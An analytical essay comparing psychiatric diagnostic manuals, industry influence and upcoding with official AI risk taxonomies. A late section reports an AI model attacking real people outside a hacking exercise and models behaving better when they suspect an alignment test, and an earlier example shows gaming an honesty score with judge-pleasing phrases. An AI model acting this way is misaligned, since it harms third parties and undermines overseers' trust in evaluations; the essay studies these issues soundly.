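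*By any Other Name …* quotes Leonid Plyushch, a Ukrainian mathematician and dissident, on his meeting with Snezhnevsky. Plyushch asked for objective tests and for a psychiatrist whom he or his wife trusted. Snezhnevsky told him that recordings of the brain's electrical activity, psychological tests and biochemistry proved nothing. This was close to the truth about psychiatry, since doctors still have no laboratory test that confirms schizophrenia, but it meant that Plyushch could do nothing to show that he was well.

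A broad definition was not enough to cause the abuse. New York psychiatrists also diagnosed schizophrenia very freely in the 1960s, but no comparable campaign against dissidents followed. Van Voren writes that a small group loyal to the state dominated Soviet psychiatry. The diagnosis was useful to the authorities because it let them treat criticism of the government as a symptom, whereas a defendant in a political trial could argue that the criticism was right.

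Spitzer's rule would have given dissidents little protection, because a man who had lost his job for his opinions could look socially impaired. DSM-III later added that a conflict between a person and society is not by itself a disorder. Boorse and Wakefield can go further and call a dissident's diagnosis false unless some mechanism in him had failed. But Snezhnevsky's followers claimed that dissidents did have a hidden illness, so requiring a dysfunction protects people only if someone independent of the state can check for it.

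### Harm and dysfunction in an AI model

Wakefield's two-part test needs some changes before it can apply to AI. Harm has to mean harm to users or other people, because nobody has established whether a model can suffer. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) similarly argues that a theory of psychopathology for AI should not presuppose subjective experience.

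Models did not evolve, so "natural function" needs a replacement too. One candidate is whatever training rewarded, since training strengthens rewarded behaviour much as natural selection preserves traits that help animals reproduce. The other is what the designers intended. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines an AI system's technical function this way. Wakefield never had to choose between the two because animals have no designer.

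Suppose a company trains a model on users' ratings, and users give high ratings to praise. A man asks the model about his plan to put his savings into a failing restaurant, gets the reply that the plan is brilliant, and loses the money. The reply harmed him, but it was the kind of reply that training rewarded, so on the first reading nothing has gone wrong inside the model and it has no disorder. On the second reading, it has a disorder if the designers wanted honest advice but not if they only wanted people to keep chatting, so a company could avoid the label by having worse intentions.

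Regulators should not accept either result. Product law does better by distinguishing manufacturing faults from design faults, and a maker can be liable for both. A ladder that snaps because of a bad weld has a manufacturing fault, while one built exactly to plan but too narrow to stand safely has a design fault. The flattering model also has a design fault.

Suppose a model occasionally puts a Russian word into an English pancake recipe. Training did not reward this and the designers did not want it, so it is a dysfunction on either reading. The user is amused and asks for a translation. Wakefield's test would not count this as a disorder, because it requires harm. Boorse would count it, as he counts emphysema without symptoms.

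Boorse's answer is more useful here. The same glitch could make the instructions for a medicine unreadable, so an auditor has good reason to record it even if it hasn't yet harmed anyone. A regulator could record many faults and penalise far fewer, just as an insurer covers only some of the diseases in a medical textbook.

One government may want a refusal that another considers a defect. For example, a user might ask how many people Chinese troops killed in Beijing in June 1989. A company that wants to register its model in China would probably train it to refuse. An American agency that bought the same model could call the refusal a failure of truth-seeking, since an honest answer would give the range of estimates and explain why they differ.

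Training rewarded the refusal and the designers intended it, so there is no dysfunction on either reading. Whether there is harm depends on who judges, since Chinese officials would see harm in the answer and American officials would see it in the refusal. Wakefield judges harm by the standards of the person's culture, but a model sold in both countries has no single culture. More testing could establish how often the model refuses, but the two governments could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether it is too high or too low.

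### The same answer under three official lists

A teacher asks a model for a short profile of Taiwan to put on a classroom wall. The model writes that Taiwan governs itself and elects its own president, and that in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage, "a step forward for equality". Officials would probably judge the profile as follows.

| Official phrase | Likely verdict | Part that matters |
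|---|---|---|
| "Misalignment with human values" (EU) | No fault | The praise for equality fits the EU's emphasis on fundamental rights |
| "Ideological neutrality" (US) | Possible breach, if the developer built in the opinion | "A step forward for equality", which the teacher did not ask for |
| "Socialist core values" (China) | Violation | Taiwan's self-government, which officials would treat as a threat to national unity |

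The developer could satisfy the American agency by deleting the last phrase, and the Chinese authorities by deleting the part about self-government. If it deleted both, the profile would leave out something a pupil ought to know about Taiwan.

The three phrases also differ in how openly they show whose values they contain. People around the world disagree deeply about same-sex marriage, yet "human values" implies that everyone shares the same values. An official has to decide which opinions are ideological and which are common sense, so "neutrality" involves someone's values even though the word implies otherwise. The Chinese phrase is the most open because it is the only one that names the outlook behind it, though Chinese companies have the least freedom to object to it.

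### Stating the value premise

*Defining mental illnesses* argues that an official list can be legitimate even if values always enter into it. The makers of a classification, it says, should be open about their values and ask a wide range of people about them. The paper also suggests that people agree on more than the controversies imply, such as the importance of dignity and self-determination.

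A table in *Values and DSM-5* suggests what such openness could look like. It shows how much weight each party gave to each value when considering a proposed diagnosis for people with mild symptoms who might later become psychotic. Researchers, the DSM-5 committee on psychotic disorders and patient groups all put great weight on relieving suffering and preventing psychosis. Allen Frances put less weight on those goals and more on the danger of stigma and needless drugs. The patient groups also shared his concerns, which a count of supporters and opponents would hide.

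Wang usefully suggests separating disputes about values from disputes about consequences. When WHO considered adding gaming disorder to ICD-11, many experts disagreed about whether the label would stigmatise ordinary players, which is a question about consequences that researchers can study. Research cannot settle whether a classification should put the needs of clinicians above those of researchers, because that is a dispute about values. For such disputes, Wang recommends having several classifications for different purposes.

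The American neutrality rule could be rewritten along these lines to say, for example, that a model should not take sides on questions that divide the main parties, because the government wants staff of every political view to trust the tool. A vendor could dislike that aim and still know what to build. An auditor could check whether the model took sides, and researchers could test whether staff trusted the model more under the rule.

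Similarly, when the American Psychiatric Association adopted its new definition in 1973, it also adopted a separate *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights*, which deplored discrimination in jobs and housing. Someone could therefore accept either the definition or the political position while disputing the other.

A premise can be stated openly and still be bad. A government could honestly announce that it wants models to protect the ruling party from criticism. Even that would be better than calling criticism "misinformation", because people would know what they were being asked to accept.

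### Which entries people will fight over

Disputes about official AI taxonomies will probably centre on entries whose wording makes a value judgement look like a fact, such as "misalignment", "truth-seeking" and "bias". People who reject the value behind such an entry have to dispute the evidence, as both sides did over whether homosexuality was a disorder, and new evidence then does not end the argument. An openly stated prohibition, such as a ban on pornography, should lead to narrower disputes about whether a particular picture falls under it.

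Vagueness could produce the same pattern, because many of these entries are also vague. If vagueness is the cause, most of the disputes should die down once officials publish detailed examples, whereas if values are the cause, people should start to dispute the examples.

Researchers could test the prediction by having several people sort the entries in official lists by whether they are worded as facts, before any disputes arise, and then collecting the first 50 formal complaints, appeals and lawsuits. They should leave out countries where companies cannot safely complain, and allow for how often officials apply each entry. The prediction would have failed if the entries worded as facts attracted no more than their share of the disputes, or if most disputes about them ended when officials published examples.

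## How money, professions and governments shape the categories

Twelve experts revised the mood disorders for DSM-5 and dropped the exclusion for grief, so more mourners now qualify for a diagnosis of depression. Eight of the experts had disclosed financial ties to industry. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) reports that Pfizer and Eli Lilly, which both sold antidepressants, each had ties to five of the twelve. Some of the mourners who now qualify will take a drug that one of these companies developed.

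This looks like stakeholder capture, in which a classification comes to serve a group that helps write it or is judged by it. But the committee also had a respectable argument, since no other loss had ever blocked the diagnosis, and it might have made the same decision without the payments. Evidence of capture has to show that the influence changed the decision, which is much harder than showing that someone received money.

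### Drug company money on the DSM panels

People working on DSM-IV did not have to disclose their financial interests, so Lisa Cosgrove, Sheldon Krimsky and two colleagues searched published sources for the financial ties of 170 panel members. Their 2006 paper, *Financial ties between DSM-IV panel members and the pharmaceutical industry*, reported ties for 95 of them (56 per cent), including everyone on the panels for mood disorders and for schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders. Research funding was the most common kind of tie.

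The American Psychiatric Association made financial disclosure mandatory for DSM-5. In *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry*, Cosgrove and Krimsky (2012) used the new disclosures to repeat the analysis for 141 panel members and the 29 members of the task force that led the revision. On the task force, 69 per cent had industry ties, up from 57 per cent for DSM-IV. All seven members of the sleep disorders panel had ties. Cosgrove and Krimsky concluded that disclosure had not reduced financial conflicts, although the share of members with ties fell from 100 to 67 per cent on the mood panel and from 100 to 83 per cent on the psychosis panel.

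The association replied that 72 per cent of its 153 contributors had reported no industry ties in the past year (*Psychiatric News' Article Misrepresents Industry Ties of DSM Workers (2012)*). Cosgrove answered that her figures covered the three years before each person's appointment. Both can be right, because many members gave up their ties when they joined. Which period matters depends on how the influence works. Ending the payments should help if experts are hoping for next year's consulting fee, but it may not if years of company-sponsored work have shaped how they think about a disorder.

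The association's president, John Oldham, objected more convincingly that journals had not required disclosure before 1994 either, so a search of published sources probably missed many of the DSM-IV ties. The rise in ties on the task force could simply reflect better records.

Later researchers could use Open Payments, a government database in which companies must report what they pay American doctors. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues identified 168 people who had worked on the 2022 text revision, including 92 doctors based in the United States. Between 2016 and 2019, 55 of those 92 doctors received a total of $14.24 million from industry.

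Research funding made up 70 per cent of the industry money, according to BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry*. The remaining $4.3 million or so averages about $78,000 per paid doctor over four years, but the doctors almost certainly did not share it equally. Aaron Mitchell, a health services researcher, told The Transmitter he suspects that a few received large sums and many received no more than a free meal. Of the six task force members in the study, who led the work, only two received any payments, and these came to $196.02 and $792.67.

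### Disclosure and its gaps

The DSM-5 rules let panel members receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and own up to $50,000 of drug company shares. Cosgrove and Krimsky found that members did not have to disclose unrestricted research grants or say how much they had received from anyone. Members could also list fees for talks as "honoraria" without revealing that they belonged to a speakers' bureau, in which a company pays people to present its product and can usually control what they say. No member reported belonging to one, but a web search showed that 15 per cent had disclosed elsewhere that they were on a company's speakers' bureau or advisory board.

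The American Psychiatric Association's *Disclosure of Affiliations and Interests Policy* (2023) is stricter for the manual's leaders. They and their spouses may together receive no more than $5,000 a year for direct services such as consulting, and most members of each leading group must have no interest in industry. But the cap excludes research support, the largest category in the 2024 study, and the association keeps the dollar amounts confidential. The experts who review the text of individual sections need only disclose their interests.

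Excluding research money is defensible because it goes to a university rather than to the scientist personally, but it can still matter a great deal to a scientist whose laboratory would close without it.

In its reply to the 2024 study, the American Psychiatric Association said that a conflict-of-interest editor had examined every proposed change to DSM-5-TR. It said it had rejected any change that might benefit industry if the proposer's interests could have affected it. It added that the critics had not found any biased text. That is a fair challenge, but it was hard for the critics to meet. The association had posted contributors' disclosures online for DSM-5, but The Hospitalist reports that it did not do so for DSM-5-TR, so outsiders could not easily compare a change with the interests of the person who proposed it.

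Publishing the disclosures would not remove the bias. The *PLoS Medicine* editorial *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012) raised the concern that disclosure can make it worse. Advisers may feel freer to favour a sponsor once they have warned people about the connection.

### Tests for an effect on decisions

Moynihan and colleagues looked at 16 publications in which expert panels had changed the definitions of 14 common conditions, from high blood pressure to depression. Ten widened the definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. On average, 75 per cent of panel members had ties to industry. None of the panels had rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do.

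As Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge, these figures cannot show that the ties caused the widening, because the study had no comparison group of panels without ties. On the one panel that narrowed its definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties.

A better test compares the decisions of people with and without ties. This is possible at the FDA, where advisory committees vote on questions about individual drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Compared with members without ties, those with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If 60 per cent of members without ties supported a drug, these ratios would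 imply support of about 69 and 88 per cent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more favourable than members with none.

Other studies of the FDA's committees have had mixed results. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 of these studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found that some showed no significant link between members' financial ties and their votes. The link was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in favour of the product.

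The evidence on treatment guidelines points the same way but is weaker. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, found that guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, which includes 1, meaning no effect. When they added advisory reports, opinion pieces and review articles, the estimate was still 1.26 but the interval excluded 1. However, most of the studies compared documents that also differed in other ways, such as which drug they covered.

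Money therefore probably has a moderate effect on experts' judgements, particularly when an expert depends on one company. None of these studies tests whether money changed a DSM criterion, which would be difficult because panels that work by consensus leave no individual votes to compare.

Professional interests may matter as well. Radiologists carry out breast cancer screening, so they have a professional interest in it even if they have never taken money from a company. Nejstgaard and colleagues describe a study of 12 guidelines on this screening, in which guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend it routinely. With so few guidelines, the difference could easily be due to chance.

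### Influence from outside the panel

A company can influence a panel without having a seat on it by paying for the studies the panel reads. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes research by Ahn and colleagues in which drug trials had 3.57 times the odds of a positive result when the lead investigators had financial ties to industry. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, for instance if companies give their most promising drugs to the experienced investigators they already work with.

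Drug companies also have an interest in what people call a condition. *Industry influence on mental health research* explains that in the United States and New Zealand they can advertise prescription drugs to the public, but only for specific approved diseases. This makes it hard to advertise a drug for a complaint without a recognised name.

Katherine Angel's history of "female sexual dysfunction" shows how a diagnostic name can spread without having its own entry in the DSM. In *Contested psychiatric ontology and feminist critique*, Angel (2012) notes that the manual had separate entries for problems with desire, arousal, orgasm and pain, but never one called female sexual dysfunction. The phrase appeared in about half a dozen journal articles in the 1970s, as many in the 1980s, and more than 500 from the 1990s on. The increase came around the time that Viagra went on sale for men in 1998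 and drug companies began looking for an equivalent for women. A 1999 article described female sexual dysfunction as a single, progressive condition that affected 30 to 50 per cent of women.

Doctors had written about the underlying complaints for decades under names such as "frigidity", so companies did not invent them. Some feminists welcomed the new name because medicine had neglected women's sexuality, while others thought its main purpose was to sell drugs.

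The organisation that owns a manual also has interests. The American Psychiatric Association sells the DSM, appoints the people who revise it and enforces its own rules on conflicts of interest. Rules for panel members do not cover the organisation's own income. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that 60 of 95 medical organisations that wrote guidelines received money from biomedical companies, but only 4 of their 290 guidelines disclosed such relationships. WHO gives the ICD away free, so it has no interest in sales, but it answers to governments.

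### Veterans and post-traumatic stress disorder

DSM-II had no entry for the effects of combat, which made it hard for Vietnam veterans to get help. Bloom (2000), in *Our Hearts and Our Hopes are Turned to Peace*, writes that the Veterans Administration (VA), which ran the veterans' hospitals, did not count symptoms as service-related if they appeared more than a year after discharge. Its doctors often diagnosed these men with paranoid schizophrenia or a character disorder instead.

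Chaim Shatan, a New York psychoanalyst, described Vietnam veterans' condition as "post-Vietnam syndrome" in the New York Times in 1972. He and the psychiatrist Robert Lifton had been meeting veterans in discussion groups and openly opposed the war. They guessed that 20 per cent of those who served in Vietnam were suffering serious psychological harm. The VA estimated that 5 per cent had combat-related symptoms.

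The missing entry also mattered in court. A public defender argued that a veteran was not guilty because of a war neurosis, and the judge rejected the defence on the grounds that no such diagnosis existed. *The Politics of PTSD*, in Psychotherapy Networker, recounts how Shatan then learned that Robert Spitzer had no plans to add one to DSM-III. Shatan, Lifton and others organised a campaign. According to The VVA Veteran, a veteran named Jack Smith sat on the subcommittee that considered the question. In January 1978 Spitzer's committee accepted a description that covered both combat veterans and Holocaust survivors (*For PTSD Care, It’s a Long Way From Vietnam to Iraq*), and PTSD entered the manual in 1980.

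*Vets' PTSD Claims Trigger Study of Diagnostic Criteria*, in Psychiatric News, reports that disability payments for PTSD rose from $1.7 billion in 1999 to $4.3 billion a few years later, mostly because of Vietnam-era veterans, and that the VA asked outside experts to re-examine the standards for diagnosis and benefits.

So people who stood to gain from a category helped to write it, as critics say drug companies do. Yet PTSD was among the diagnoses on which clinicians agreed most in the DSM-5 field trials. Research also supported the campaign. *Development of the new CPTSD diagnosis for ICD-11* gives the psychiatrist Mardi Horowitz's detailed studies of reactions to stress as much credit as the political advocacy.

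Leaving a diagnosis out of a manual can also serve an interest, though an omission is less likely to attract attention than an entry. As long as the old manual lacked PTSD, the government saved money and veterans went without treatment. *The Traumatic Event in the Age of PTSD* describes a similar problem for Holocaust survivors in West Germany, where psychiatrists blamed survivors' suffering on their childhoods and compensation cases lasted for decades.

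### Gaming disorder and "old age" in ICD-11

Trade associations for games companies wanted gaming disorder removed from ICD-11 and asked WHO to reconsider. ICD-11 defines the disorder as a loss of control over gaming, in which gaming takes priority over other activities and continues despite the harm it causes, normally for at least a year. Drug companies may gain customers from a new diagnosis, but this one offers games companies no such benefit and gives them a reputation for making people ill.

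The industry's interest does not show that its objection was wrong. Independent researchers also thought the evidence was too thin. Some critics alleged that Asian governments had pressed for the diagnosis, but WHO kept the entry and maintained that its decision rested on evidence reviews and expert consensus.

The dispute over "old age" ended differently. WHO planned to rename the ICD-10 entry "senility" as "old age" in ICD-11. Doctors and organisations of older people, especially in Latin America, campaigned against the new name because they feared that it would encourage discrimination and that doctors would record "old age" without looking for a treatable illness. WHO gave way and chose "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity".

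The campaigners changed the name, but the entry remains, and a hurried doctor can use it in much the same way. Public campaigns often concentrate on names because anyone can understand what is wrong with a name. A petition about the minimum duration of a symptom is much harder to organise, even though changing the duration may affect more people.

### Who wrote the AI lists

The preface to China's standard names 41 drafting organisations, of which 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, Ant, Lenovo and MiniMax. The rest are state bodies, laboratories and universities, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Some of the companies, such as Qihoo and Topsec, sell cybersecurity products, so they may gain from strict testing that an AI developer would rather avoid.

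The preface does not show who asked for what. The state presumably insisted on the group of risks about "socialist core values", since companies had no commercial reason to want it. Developers had more reason to care about the 90 per cent pass mark and the method that lets them write their own test questions. But not all of the text was easy on developers. In a note on the translation of the Standardization Administration of China's standard, the editors write that the final version is much more detailed than an earlier draft, including on how to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data.

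The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead drafting of the Code of Practice. The chairs responsible for the safety chapter say they wrote several drafts over nine months and took comments from developers, civil society and independent experts. They describe "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the large developers had been invited to special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer ways to take part.

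Early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Critics saw this as a concession to industry. It may instead follow from the chairs' reading of the AI Act. The safety chapter deals only with the Act's extra obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models. The chairs take these obligations to cover only risks specific to such models' capabilities, and quite simple software can discriminate. "Discriminatory bias" still appears among the Code's ten propensities, so someone who checked only the category names would not notice that the duty attached to it had become weaker.

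Technical standards are another way to influence European law, because companies that follow the official standards for high-risk AI systems are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the 143 members it counted on the committee writing these standards came from companies or consultancies. As with the DSM panels, this count is not evidence of what the members changed.

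The two American principles came directly from the White House, without an expert panel. This left companies less room to influence the wording than they had in China or Europe. But OMB did not write a test for neutrality, so vendors can still influence how agencies measure it.

| List | Who wrote it | Where developers have most say |
|---|---|---|
| China's standard | State bodies, companies and universities | The test questions |
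| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs, after consultation | Each company's criteria for acceptable risk |
| OMB's two principles | The White House and OMB | The evidence they give agencies |
| Anthropic's catalogue | Anthropic | The whole method |

### Whether the people with the knowledge need a vote

The American Psychiatric Association argues, plausibly, that excluding everyone with industry ties would often mean losing the people who know a disorder best. Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that industry ties may go together with relevant expertise, since companies want to consult people who know the subject.

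The argument is even stronger for AI. A psychiatrist can examine a depressed patient without a drug company's permission, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Developers also know what they trained the model on and which faults they have already tried to fix. A committee without this knowledge might ban something that no engineer can prevent, or require a test that every model has already learned to pass.

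A committee can use experts' knowledge without giving them a vote. Cosgrove and Krimsky propose that experts with industry ties should advise the DSM panels when nobody independent has the expertise, but have no authority over the decisions. A regulator could do the same with AI developers by requiring evidence from them and publishing their comments on each draft.

Inviting several rival companies would only partly help. The FDA study found no clear bias among advisers with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors, perhaps because those ties gave them opposing interests. Rival AI companies would similarly stop one another from getting a test that suits a single model. But their rivalry would do little to keep the pass mark high, because they all benefit from a lower one.

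Governments can also employ people who understand the technology. The chairs of the EU Code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They cited the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such recruits may still own shares in their old companies or hope to return, so they need rules like those for the DSM's leaders. Even so, a regulator with its own engineers does not have to rely on developers to tell it what is possible.

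Experts in measurement would be useful too. Cosgrove told The Transmitter that the DSM's overseers should include specialists who can predict how a change in criteria would affect the wider population. A statistician could calculate how many current models would fail at pass marks of 90 and 95 per cent before an AI committee chose between them.

### Where capture is likely to appear first

Developers will probably influence omissions, thresholds and accepted tests before they influence the names of categories. Of the ten wider definitions that Moynihan and colleagues identified, only two involved new categories of early disease. Four lowered a threshold, and four relied on earlier diagnosis or a different test. AI companies have an interest in narrower definitions, but they can seek them through the same parts of a list. A developer gains little if officials rename "manipulation", and the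 change would attract attention. It gains much more if the definition excludes advertising, the pass mark falls by five points, or the regulator accepts the developer's own choice of judge.

Large companies may sometimes support stricter rules, such as an expensive test that small competitors cannot afford. Companies that sell tests will want more of them. A list could therefore become longer and stricter in places and still serve the interests of those who helped to write it.

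Researchers could check this by comparing the first public draft of each official list with the final text and all comments submitted in between. They should sort the changes developers requested by whether they concern names, coverage, thresholds or tests. Some requests will succeed because they are sensible, so independent engineers should first rate the merit of each one without knowing who made it. If, across the first ten lists, officials accepted developers' requests no more often than equally good requests from others, there would be little sign of capture. If developers had an advantage but it was greatest for names, capture would be real, but this prediction would be wrong about where it occurs.

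## How people and AI systems change in response to being classified

A company that fails to change the wording of a list can still change its own place on it. It can record a more favourable label if it does its own labelling, or, if someone else scores it, raise the score without improving the behaviour the score is meant to measure. People can also change without any such calculation, when they learn about the category they have been put in and begin to behave differently. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, because the category may then have to be revised to fit their new behaviour.

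### Recording the label that pays

Many of the diagnosis groups by which Medicare pays hospitals used to come in pairs, and patients who had complications or were over 69 went into the higher-paying group. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule, which sharply changed prices for 43 per cent of admissions. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found that hospitals responded mainly by upcoding patients into the groups whose prices had risen most, and that for-profit hospitals did this more than others. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more of the patients who had become profitable, or gave them more or better care. Sicker patients are an unlikely explanation for the shift, because patients would have had to become sicker mainly in the diagnoses whose prices had risen most.

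In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) studied pneumonia and respiratory infections, which doctors often find hard to tell apart. Hospitals received about $2,000 more for treating a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 at for-profit hospitals, and 37 at hospitals that had converted to for-profit status. A change of ownership does not alter a patient's infection, though it may attract different patients. Some non-profit hospitals with many for-profit neighbours upcoded (assigned patients to a better-paid diagnosis than was justified) almost as much as those neighbours, which suggests that competition spreads the practice.

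Private insurers have a similar incentive. More than half of the people eligible for Medicare now choose a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the plan more for members with higher risk scores, which are based on their diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that these scores were 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people's scores would have been in traditional Medicare. To rule out the possibility that private plans attract sicker people, they looked at whole local markets. If people switch to private plans and nobody's health changes, the average score for the market should stay the same. Instead, it rose as private plans gained members.

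The latest official estimate comes from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. It projects that private plans' risk scores will be about 10 per cent too high in 2026. Medicare must by law cut all of these scores by at least 5.9 per cent. That still leaves them about 4 per cent too high (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035), an excess that costs the government about $22 billion.

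The industry disputes the size of the effect. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memorandum for an insurers' advocacy group, cites a government analysis that puts the difference at 1.5 to 2 per cent. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, note that few people dispute the direction of the effect. Part of the gap comes from private plans recording real illnesses more fully, not from fraud, because most doctors in traditional Medicare earn nothing extra by recording a diagnosis and so leave some out.

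A uniform cut penalises plans that code with restraint and still leaves aggressive ones with a profit. In 2024, 16 per cent of private plan members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight organisations had scores more than 20 per cent above the traditional Medicare level. A better remedy, which Geruso suggested in UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs* (2015), is to give less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. Medicare has since phased in a new formula designed to reduce the effect of coding differences, and MedPAC estimates that it narrowed the gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of three years.

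Payment can also push doctors towards a milder label. Kathryn Rost and colleagues surveyed American primary care doctors for *The Deliberate Misdiagnosis of Major Depression in Primary Care* (1994). About half said that in the previous two weeks they had knowingly recorded a different diagnosis, such as fatigue or insomnia, for a patient with major depression. Many gave uncertainty about the diagnosis as their reason, and nearly as many said they might not get paid for treating depression. Others wanted to protect the patient's chances of getting insurance later.

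AI developers are more likely to behave like these doctors than like the hospitals, because official AI lists attach penalties, not payments, to labels. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files and then tells the customer that the files never existed. Under the EU's list, the developer could report this as unreliable performance or as deception, and it has a reason to prefer the first. The European Commission's safety chapter states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which weakens that reason slightly. Regulators should also be careful with raw counts of reported faults, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more faults than a careless one. Penalizing each reported fault would discourage developers from searching.

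### Raising the score alone

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, where central banks had noticed a stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but it broke down when they tried to use it to guide policy. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. If a school's funding depends on its maths results, Goodhart's observation implies that the results will become a worse guide to how much maths the pupils know, and Campbell's implies that the teaching will suffer as well, perhaps because teachers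 drop history.

A small example shows how the collapse happens. A regulator scores three companies' models for honesty. Part of each score reflects how honest the model is, and the rest comes from phrases the judge happens to like, such as "I may be wrong, but". At first every model earns 5 points from such phrases, so the scores rank the companies correctly.

| Company | Honesty | Points for phrases | Score | Points for phrases after the pass mark | Score after the pass mark |
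|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 85 |
| B | 70 | 5 | 75 | 10 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 65 | 20 | 80 |

The regulator then sets a pass mark of 80. Gaining a point costs a company $3 million if it makes its model more honest and $1 million if it teaches the model the phrases. B can therefore pass for $5 million instead of $15 million, and C for $15 million instead of $45 million, so both teach the phrases. All three companies now pass, and the average score has risen from 75 to about 82, but average honesty is still 70 and B and C now have the same score.

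The outcome depends on which kind of point is cheaper. If the regulator used several different judges, so that a point from phrases cost $4 million, B and C would do better to make their models more honest.

A score can also mislead when no one has trained the model to game the test. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Suppose a company tested 27 equally good versions, each score had a typical random error of 10 points, and the company published only the best score. That score would be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage would be genuine. Meta also entered a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. A regulator can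 prevent both problems by requiring companies to register each version before testing and to report every result.

### Behaviour when a model recognises a test

A test can mislead even if the developer has not tuned the model to it, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

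Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then tested eight models in similar simulated exercises (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in more than half of its runs, while Anthropic's later models almost never did. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they keep to the limits people set. The institute could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

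A test may exaggerate the danger if the model thinks the people in it are simulated, because it may then do things that it would not do to real people. The test may also understate the danger if the model thinks its alignment is being tested and behaves better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation. This seems right, particularly because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated, for poor reasons, during the original incident. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

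The researchers also found a gap between models' answers and their actions. As they gave Mythos 5 more evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise, it answered more often, when asked, that an attack would be harmful, but it kept attacking just as often. A questionnaire about values could therefore give such a model a good label and miss its harmful behaviour. All of these results come from cybersecurity exercises, and the researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

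Training could unintentionally make models more likely to behave well only when tested. If a developer penalises bad behaviour only in obvious tests, a model can avoid the penalty by behaving well everywhere or by learning to recognise tests and behaving well only in them. Developers can reduce this risk by training and testing on situations that closely resemble ordinary use.

### Hacking's looping effects

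Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, and DSM-III made it an official diagnosis in 1980. Hacking writes in his essay *Making Up People* that early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then treated large numbers as typical, and new patients knew from books and television what the condition looked like.

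Ian Hacking argued that calling something a quark makes no difference to the quark, because it cannot know what people call it. A person with a diagnosis, however, can accept the label, resist it, or join a group of people who share it, and any of these may change how the person behaves. If enough people change, the old description no longer fits.

Critics have questioned whether the patients' awareness was the cause. Many therapists who treated multiple personality used hypnosis and asked to speak to hidden personalities, so the therapists may have produced the extra personalities themselves. In that case there would still be a loop, but it would run through the therapist, and the remedy would be to change how therapists ask questions.

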